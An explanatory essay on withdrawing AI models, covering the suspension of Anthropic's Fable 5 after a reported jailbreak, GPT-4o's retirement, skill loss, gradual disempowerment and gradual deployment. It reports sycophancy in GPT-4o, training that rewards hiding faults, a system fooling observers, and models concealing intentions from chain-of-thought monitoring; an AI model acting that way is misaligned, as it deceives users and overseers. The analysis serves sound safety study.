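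When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the government's case must have rested on something other than the general quality of Fable 5's safeguards.

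### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

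Both are hard to apply to a hosted model. A customer who uses Fable 5 exchanges text with Anthropic's servers and never receives the model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no code or technology was transferred. Congress has been considering a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the military intelligence rule covers particular uses and countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

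Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Members of Congress had already asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies.

No court settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing access to Fable 5. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic chose to obey it on the day it arrived. A government can apparently get a hosted model withdrawn within hours on uncertain legal authority, at least from a company within its jurisdiction.

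### How access returned

On June 26 the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after about 18 days. At first, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other partners.

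By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak would have to get far past them before it released anything dangerous. The new classifier widened that margin, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

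Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The law did not require anyone to approve the model, though. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that weeks earlier the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

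The most useful result may be a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique Amazon found would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have helped on June 12, when Anthropic and the government had no common standard for judging Amazon's finding. However, the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used to judge, so outsiders would have reason to check the scores.

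### What users did in the meantime

Anyone who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 at once, and many had been using it a few days earlier. Some evidence about those who went elsewhere comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) totals OpenRouter's June traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The Anthropic volumes below are its share multiplied by the total.

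| Week of June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume (trillion tokens) | Z.ai's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 launched and suspended) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 (Z.ai released GLM-5.2) | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost customers to Z.ai because of the suspension, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. Anthropic's volume in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than before Fable 5 came out. GLM-5.2 was new, cheap and good at programming, and would have gained users anyway. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, so they may not resemble Anthropic's customers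 in general.

If some people switched to GLM-5.2 because of the suspension, they moved to a model with weaker safeguards, since it had refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. The weaker safeguards matter little for a company building a booking system, but more for the few users with criminal plans.

The suspension also interrupted defensive work. Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the halt cut short early cybersecurity experiments with the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Developers and businesses abroad began to reconsider how much they wanted to depend on American technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

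Common advice after the suspension was to keep a second company's model ready. A backup makes a withdrawal less damaging for customers, and so easier for a developer or government to order. It also makes withdrawal less effective against misuse, because a criminal's software can switch models automatically too.

### Whether the suspension was worth its cost

The suspension probably achieved very little against the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic's error message directed people to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so nearly everyone the suspension would have stopped had an equally good alternative.

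The case for the suspension is stronger if its purpose was to guard against a worse jailbreak, one that would have given the public the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. No other company offered that ability publicly in June. Nobody had found such a jailbreak by the end of the month, but officials could not know that on June 12. Let *q* be the chance that, without the suspension, someone would have found one and used it during those 18 days, *H* the harm this would have caused, and *C* the cost of the suspension to users and defenders. The suspension was then worthwhile if

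q × H > C

If *q* was 1%, the harm had to be more than 100 times the cost. A large attack on banks or hospitals could do that much harm. But *q* should include only attacks that Anthropic's monitoring would have failed to stop in time. The comparison should also be with the best available alternative, not only with doing nothing.

There were more precise alternatives. Anthropic had already cut off SK Telecom without affecting anyone else, and it later blocked the Amazon technique without withdrawing the model. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to tell them apart from Americans. The ability to distinguish between groups of users is the kind of control that O'Brien and colleagues would have a developer build in the preparation stage, although checking every customer's nationality would burden millions of people for the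 sake of a rare emergency.

The new classifier took up to two and a half weeks to arrive, so it was not an option on June 12. Anthropic could perhaps have restricted Fable 5's programming features for everyone until the classifier was ready, but neither side mentions such an offer in its account. Both sides seem to have considered only keeping the whole model available or withdrawing it entirely.

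OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because it made the decision alone, but it had also been free to overrule its testers a few days before. Fable 5's developer saw no need to act, and the government forced it to. This kind of outside power is useful when a company has a commercial reason to play down a danger, but harmful when officials misjudge the danger or have other quarrels with the company. The faulty version of GPT-4o and Fable 5 had each been in use for only days, so neither case shows how easily anyone could withdraw a model that customers had built into their work over several years.

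### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a model prevents future harm but doesn't undo past harm, which other measures have to address. For example, someone who left a job or stopped speaking to a relative because GPT-4o encouraged it did not get the job or the relationship back when OpenAI restored the earlier version. A developer that hosts its model and keeps records of its use can sometimes trace misuse after withdrawing the model, and warn some of the people affected. Anthropic, for instance, required that it keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

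People also keep what they learned from a model after its developer withdraws it. An attacker who used the model to find a flaw in a company's software still knows about the flaw, and may have saved a working attack. The company still has to repair the software, and withdrawal may delay the repair if the company's security staff were using the same model.

A rival can use distillation to keep some of a model's abilities after the model is withdrawn. The rival sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones, all without needing the weights. Withdrawing the model early limits how many answers the rival can collect, but the rival keeps those it has saved and any models it has trained on them. Semafor reported that China could try to copy Mythos in this way if it gained access. In September 2026 the NSA and two other American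 agencies accused six companies of distillation in a joint advisory, according to the Japanese firm TIMEWELL. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had already denied distilling other companies' models. How much any of these companies copied remains in dispute.

Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model and the developer can't recall a stolen copy, just as it can't recall a published one. A developer can reduce this risk by protecting the weights and limiting how many partners hold them. It can also require those partners by contract to switch the model off on request.

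## When dependence makes withdrawal too costly

The faulty GPT-4o update and Fable 5 were only days old when their developers withdrew them, so few customers had built anything on them. A developer can switch off a three-year-old model just as fast, but by then its users may depend on it much more. An insurer that handles claims with one model must test a replacement, rewrite its instructions and retrain its staff. If it dismissed the people who used to do the work, it may have nobody to handle claims in the meantime. Some people are fond of a particular chatbot and may object to losing it. Companies that sell AI, and politicians whose regions depend on its data centres for income, also have reasons to resist restrictions.

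Economists call the burden of changing from one product to another a switching cost. A high switching cost makes anyone less likely to order a withdrawal, though it does not stop a withdrawal from working. The burden depends on what people have to give up. Replacing one model with another mostly takes time and effort, whereas giving up AI altogether would mean losing everything people use it for.

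### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how a technology becomes hard to dislodge. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two new technologies, A and B, and a long line of people who each choose one and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. One reason is that makers learn from experience. Another is that people benefit from using the same technology as others. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway when its neighbours use the same one.

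Suppose that each technology is worth 10 points to the people who prefer it and 8 to the others, and that every earlier adopter adds 0.1 points to its value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

0.1 × (A's lead in adopters) > 10 − 8

which means a lead of more than 20. People arrive in random order, so either technology may get that far ahead first, typically after a few hundred choices. From then on everyone chooses the leader, and its lead keeps growing. The winner need not be the better technology, or the safer one.

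A government that wanted the next person to choose B would have to offer more than the following subsidy:

| A's lead | If the person prefers B | If the person prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 adopters | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 adopters | 8 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 adopters | 98 points | 102 points |

Arthur concluded that once a technology has locked in, small subsidies have no effect but large ones can shift the market, and that a government with a clear favourite should support it early. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, likewise says that lock-in is hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies.

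Governments can break a lock-in that incentives for individuals cannot by ordering everyone to switch at once. Arthur gives the example of an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road, and no small reward would persuade one of them to change. But Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on September 3, 1967, after four years of preparation. A driver who switched alone would have crashed, but because everyone switched together, drivers mainly had to get used to the new side.

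Another assumption of the model is that people keep what they first choose. But ChatGPT users can quickly switch to a rival's app, and many developers use models from several companies. Arthur also noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. Lock-in is therefore more likely with something like a hospital record system built around one company's AI than with a chatbot.

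### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users, and many of them protested. The next day, it announced that Plus subscribers could keep the model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), but free users did not get it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon made the model easier for subscribers to find, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

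Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts, all with the hashtag #keep4o and dated August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories and each applied them to every post, with close agreement. About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer relied on GPT-4o for work or other projects. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6% expressed both. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of the categories.

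The way OpenAI removed the model may have made the protest worse. Of the 31 posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. But 31 posts is a small group, and the study can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest. The people who posted were among the most upset, so the percentages describe the campaign, not ChatGPT users in general.

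OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed. The protest was larger this time. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August to March and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. More than 21,000 people signed a petition, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026), but OpenAI still retired the model.

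The 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o each day were probably between half a million and 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's weekly user counts from before and after the announcement. That share also understates the model's popularity, because Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* confirms that free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. If about 8% of users paid, as in December 2026, more than 1% of those who could choose it did so each day.

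Better substitutes probably helped the second withdrawal succeed, as did the extra 190 days that subscribers had to move to them. But OpenAI also had stronger reasons to hold firm by February, because it was facing wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model. It gave only 15 days' formal notice, which does not seem to have satisfied the most committed users. Wu found that users said nothing else was equivalent in 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and cited trust or a continuing relationship in 37%. A more capable model may not be a substitute for someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a particular friend. But such people were few compared with ChatGPT's audience, since the posts Wu studied came from just 6,270 accounts.

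Attachment can be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The quality that makes the model harmful then also makes it harder to withdraw. But OpenAI had an option besides leaving GPT-4o unchanged or removing it. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected.

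OpenAI gave businesses more time than ChatGPT users. It plans to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from its programming interface on January 14, 2027, eleven months after removing the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model from the interface, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and does not explain the difference. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

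The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights now that it no longer develops the model. That would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o, but once others had copies, neither OpenAI nor anyone else could withdraw it.

### Lost skills and the enrichment paradox

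People who hand their work to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this worry into a mathematical model with three main quantities, each running from 0 to 1:

- *H* is how much of a skill people have.
- *D* is the share of tasks they delegate to AI.
- *K* is how capable the AI is, with 1 as the level of a human expert.

Skill changes over time according to

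dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation describes learning, which happens at a rate α and only through the tasks people still do themselves. They learn faster when they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. The second part describes forgetting, at a rate β that rises with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate even more.

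Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with AI of different abilities (*K*) and found that better AI can leave people much less capable. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold, *K\**, at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

Recovery is slow because people with no skill have little to build on. If the AI disappeared (*D* = 0), skill would initially grow at a rate of 0.01α starting from zero, but at about 0.26α starting from one half. Park and colleagues conclude that removing the AI can't restore a lost skill in any practical amount of time, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

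Their equation gives a less bleak answer. When *D* = 0, people need about 4.6/α to get from no skill to half of full skill. With an invented learning rate of 0.1 a year, that is 46 years, compared with 11 years for people who start with a quarter of the skill. If teachers, manuals and apprenticeships raise ε to 0.1, the 46 years fall to 23. Relearning would take centuries only if the learning rate were much lower. The rate fitted to national school results, 0.013, gives about 350 years if it is a yearly rate. But it can't describe how fast individuals learn, since children go from knowing almost no mathematics to knowing a lot within ten years.

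The best evidence is for forgetting. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. In another study, experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 21% after they had worked with AI for 12 weeks and then lost it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. These results support the idea that practice preserves skill, but not the model's more dramatic predictions. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate for each field to a single measured decline, which some rate would always match, so the fit doesn't test the model.

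They also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit was good, but the equation used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and much else changed in those schools over the same years. Nobody has observed the threshold, which comes from the simulations and ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the assumptions. They call it a hypothesis, and it ought to be testable by now, because they put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96, above that range, in April 2025. If they are right, skills should be falling steeply wherever people delegate freely.

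When an AI model is withdrawn, users' loss of skill matters mainly if no comparable model is available. An accountant who can no longer work without AI can switch to another model. The danger is greatest if a government or an accident removes many models at once, or if people need the lost skill to notice an AI's mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human reviewers in name while losing the ability to check the AI's recommendations. They do not measure how common this is, but such an organisation would be unable to carry out its plan to return to human operators.

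Regular practice may prevent some of the loss of skill. In the simulations with *K* at 0.90, doing one task in five without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and doing two in five raised it to 0.53. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand during quiet parts of a flight. Practicing without AI would also let a company find out in advance whether it could cope with a withdrawal.

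### Gradual disempowerment

Dependence might eventually take away people's power to order a withdrawal, as well as their willingness. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments depend on the taxes citizens pay out of their earnings. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence even if they kept the vote. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens.

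Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make society more dependent on AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers fewer alternatives to AI. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion and remove obstacles to more of it. People might live comfortably but no longer decide much or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could be permanent, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

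Critics doubt several parts of this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also suggests that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably shared human aims, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast so far, but a process that takes decades could be interrupted by a war, a chip shortage or a change in policy.

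Others think that people without work could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes from them. That would provide an income, at least for a time. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would receive this income only while the state still had a reason to enforce their claims to it. Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. Governments that live on oil money are often less answerable to their citizens, but Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions set up beforehand can therefore survive such a change. However, oil did not replace Norway's workers, so AI could be harder for institutions to withstand.

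The critic's question of whether people can deal with these problems as they emerge may matter most. A gradual process gives warning, and governments already measure labour's share of income. A fall from 60% to 40% would be hard to miss, and workers would still have considerable power at that point. But many voters might also be getting richer and not want to give up the gains. The argument is therefore a better reason to decide early what governments would do if labour's share fell than to believe that later action is bound to fail.

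### Leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals

Governments have curbed some technologies long after people came to depend on them. Oil companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because the lead stopped engines from knocking. By the early 1970s American refiners were adding more than 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. The Ethyl Corporation, a leading maker of the additive, challenged the order in court and lost. From 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. The agency later cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1 by January 1986.

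The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Most of the drop came from reducing lead in petrol, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead to seal food cans. A full American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after it was first sold.

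Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were phased out faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, when factories were making roughly a million tonnes a year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to a near-total ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. They have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls.

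Substitutes made both changes easier, but not all of them were ready at the start. Refiners already knew other ways to stop engine knock, but chemical companies developed some of the main replacements for CFCs only after limits were clearly coming. Regulators also allowed exceptions where substitutes were slow to arrive. Some asthma inhalers used CFCs for years after the ban, and small aircraft continued to burn leaded fuel.

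The small number of producers helped too. A few companies made the lead additive, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. An industry's political resistance can also weaken when it has a replacement to sell. DuPont at first opposed restrictions, then supported international limits once it expected to sell CFC substitutes.

Finally, scientists could measure the harm and check compliance. Blood tests measured how much lead people had absorbed, and air samples measured CFC levels in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

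AI meets these conditions only in part:

| Condition | One hosted model | One open-weight model | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Usually another model | Usually, but old copies still work | None for many uses |
| Few producers to control | One developer | One developer, but many holders | Few firms train leading models, but very many run or adapt AI |
| Measurable harm | Partly, from the developer's records | Hard to measure, because private use leaves no central record | Easier for some harms than others |

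A hosted model best meets these conditions, which is consistent with what happened to GPT-4o. Open-weight models partly resemble the CFCs that were already in refrigerators and the atmosphere when the ban began. Nobody could collect all of those CFCs, and the ozone layer will need decades to recover, but stopping new production still prevented enormous damage. However, people can copy a model as often as they like, while a refrigerator can leak its CFCs only once.

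For AI as a whole, fossil fuels may be a better comparison. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet global emissions are far higher today, largely because fossil fuels power so much of the economy and had few cheap substitutes for decades. AI is also becoming useful almost everywhere. But a government doesn't have to restrict every use of a technology at once. The United States was able to ban CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while refrigerators still depended on them, because pumps and other gases could replace them in spray cans. Similarly, the United States could forbid AI systems from shutting down parts of the power grid without human approval, as long as the grid's operators keep enough skill to make those decisions themselves.

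## Learning from gradual deployment

People take time to become dependent on a model, so a developer can correct it most easily while few people use it. In gradual deployment, the developer takes advantage of this by releasing systems in steps of rising capability or wider access and correcting them based on what it learns at each step. AI companies often call this iterative deployment.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers email and first gives it to 200 of its own staff. Within a week, several of them complain that it has accepted meetings without asking them. Engineers read the records and find that training had rewarded the assistant for finishing quickly, and that stopping to ask permission slowed it down. They change the training, check that the fault is gone and offer the assistant to 10,000 customers. The company can repeat this cycle of limited release, observation,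 diagnosis, correction and wider release with more users or a more capable assistant.

Wider access to a model reveals rarer faults. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks. If a fault appears in one task in 10,000, a test of that size has a 99.5% chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in one task in a million, the chance is only about 5%. If the public gave the model 10 million tasks a day, people would run into the rarer fault about ten times a day. Discovering the fault this way would do little harm if it caused ten rude emails, but serious harm if it caused ten hospitals to lose their patient records.

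### OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI has defended gradual deployment for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation. They could also work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low.

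OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives a fuller argument. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers would learn little directly from today's models and could best practice for AGI by treating each model as more dangerous than it seemed, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The company wrote that if progress is continuous in this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

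OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, especially those trained differently. It also said it might have to restrict some future models to trusted users or secure settings, or release only their outputs.

The argument depends on a forecast about how AI will improve, and people who reject that forecast draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. OpenAI acknowledged that people judged the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on the kind of progress they expected.

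Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to how the company treated the burden of proof. He thought the statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, went further. It argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that rather than work it out as they go. Both objections concern how much a developer must know before it takes a step, which the case for learning from each step does not settle.

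OpenAI has since become more cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that studying safety empirically could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It said it did this because developing and testing models internally had itself become riskier.

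The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the change in September by saying that older safety frameworks focused on finished models before release, while developers now need checks throughout development. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

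Altman still believes the world needs to see how models perform in real use, according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*. But OpenAI no longer treats public release as the point where serious risk begins.

### Four conditions for learning from failure

Gradual deployment works as a safety measure when failures are visible, survivable, informative about more capable systems, and correctable by the developer before the next step.

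OpenAI could see the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days because it showed up in ordinary conversations. If the same model had slowly weakened its users' ability to write, their conversations would have looked normal, and the loss might have appeared years later in exam results.

Even a small initial deployment can cause great harm. An email assistant with 200 users can embarrass those users and their contacts, but a model with as many users can hurt millions of people who don't use it if it helps one user release a virus. Publishing a model's weights is also a poor first step, even if few people download them initially, because the developer cannot take back the copies if it later discovers a serious problem.

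Developers need time to correct problems, and competition leaves them less of it. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for a release decision within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra. A developer working at that speed can respond to complaints about rudeness before the next model, but it may build several more models before anyone notices a harm that takes a year to appear. A quick correction can also stop one bad behavior without fixing its cause. If the engineers in the email example had only blocked the assistant from accepting meetings, it might have started sending invoices without permission.

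The fourth condition is the hardest to check in advance. A model that can't break out of a closed test environment may comply with its restrictions only because it can't get past them. If so, the developer can infer little from its good behaviour about how a successor that can break out would behave.

### Wentworth's argument that trial and error will fail

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, humanity will probably survive. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work. Two such cases were already familiar: a sudden jump in ability that leaves no time for correction, and an AI that behaves well in order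 to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks simpler problems are more reliable causes of failure.

Developers can train an AI system in a way that hides a problem instead of fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Customers have as much trouble as before, and the executive no longer knows about it.

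He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in much the same way. People judge a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they approve of more likely. This removes faults the judges notice and favours those they overlook. In one case, a system meant to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which made it look to human observers as if it had grasped it. The system didn't need to understand deception, because training reinforced whatever won approval.

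GPT-4o learned to flatter users after an update, partly from their ratings. This is some evidence that training on user feedback can teach a model faults that the feedback does not reveal. People who read many conversations could see the flattery, even though users rating single answers had missed it. A developer can therefore guard against the problem by monitoring the model in a way that does not affect its training.

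OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company avoids rewarding or penalising its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, so that training gives the models no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He also says that this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

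Wentworth also worries that developers won't know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, tests it, and publishes the plans. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and they wouldn't have thought of it by testing it as a generator. Asking an AI which dangers to consider might help, but people would still need a way to check its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder and gets conflicting advice about a strange powder. The lord can't tell which adviser is right without learning a lot of chemistry or risking an explosion.

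Some aims are also hard to measure. Wentworth borrows this point from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Trial and error can lower the reported figure without preventing crime, perhaps by discouraging victims from reporting it, and the result will look like success.

One objection is that organisations have always hidden their problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that until now people lacked the means to wipe themselves out. A commenter on the essay offered another explanation: a badly run company or government usually collapses and gives way to a better one before it can threaten everyone else. That protection depends on many organisations failing separately, so it would be weaker if thousands of them relied on the same few AI models and those models shared a fault.

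Another commenter objected that Wentworth had divided worlds into those where trial and error works and those where it fails, although difficulty comes in degrees. The commenter suggested that human feedback might fix some problems, hide others and still be enough to avoid disaster. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway, for commercial reasons, and that extra research on such methods would rarely determine whether disaster is avoided. He estimated a close to 100% chance that relying on trial and error would fail to align AGI.

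His examples show convincingly how trial and error can fail, but they do not justify a figure that high, because most are analogies and none measures how often developers miss serious faults. His conclusion is also about extinction. Even if he is right, correcting a model after release could prevent a large share of ordinary harms such as fraud and bad medical advice.

### The first critical try

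Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. Engineers have learned from plane crashes and bridge collapses because people survived to study them. If the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

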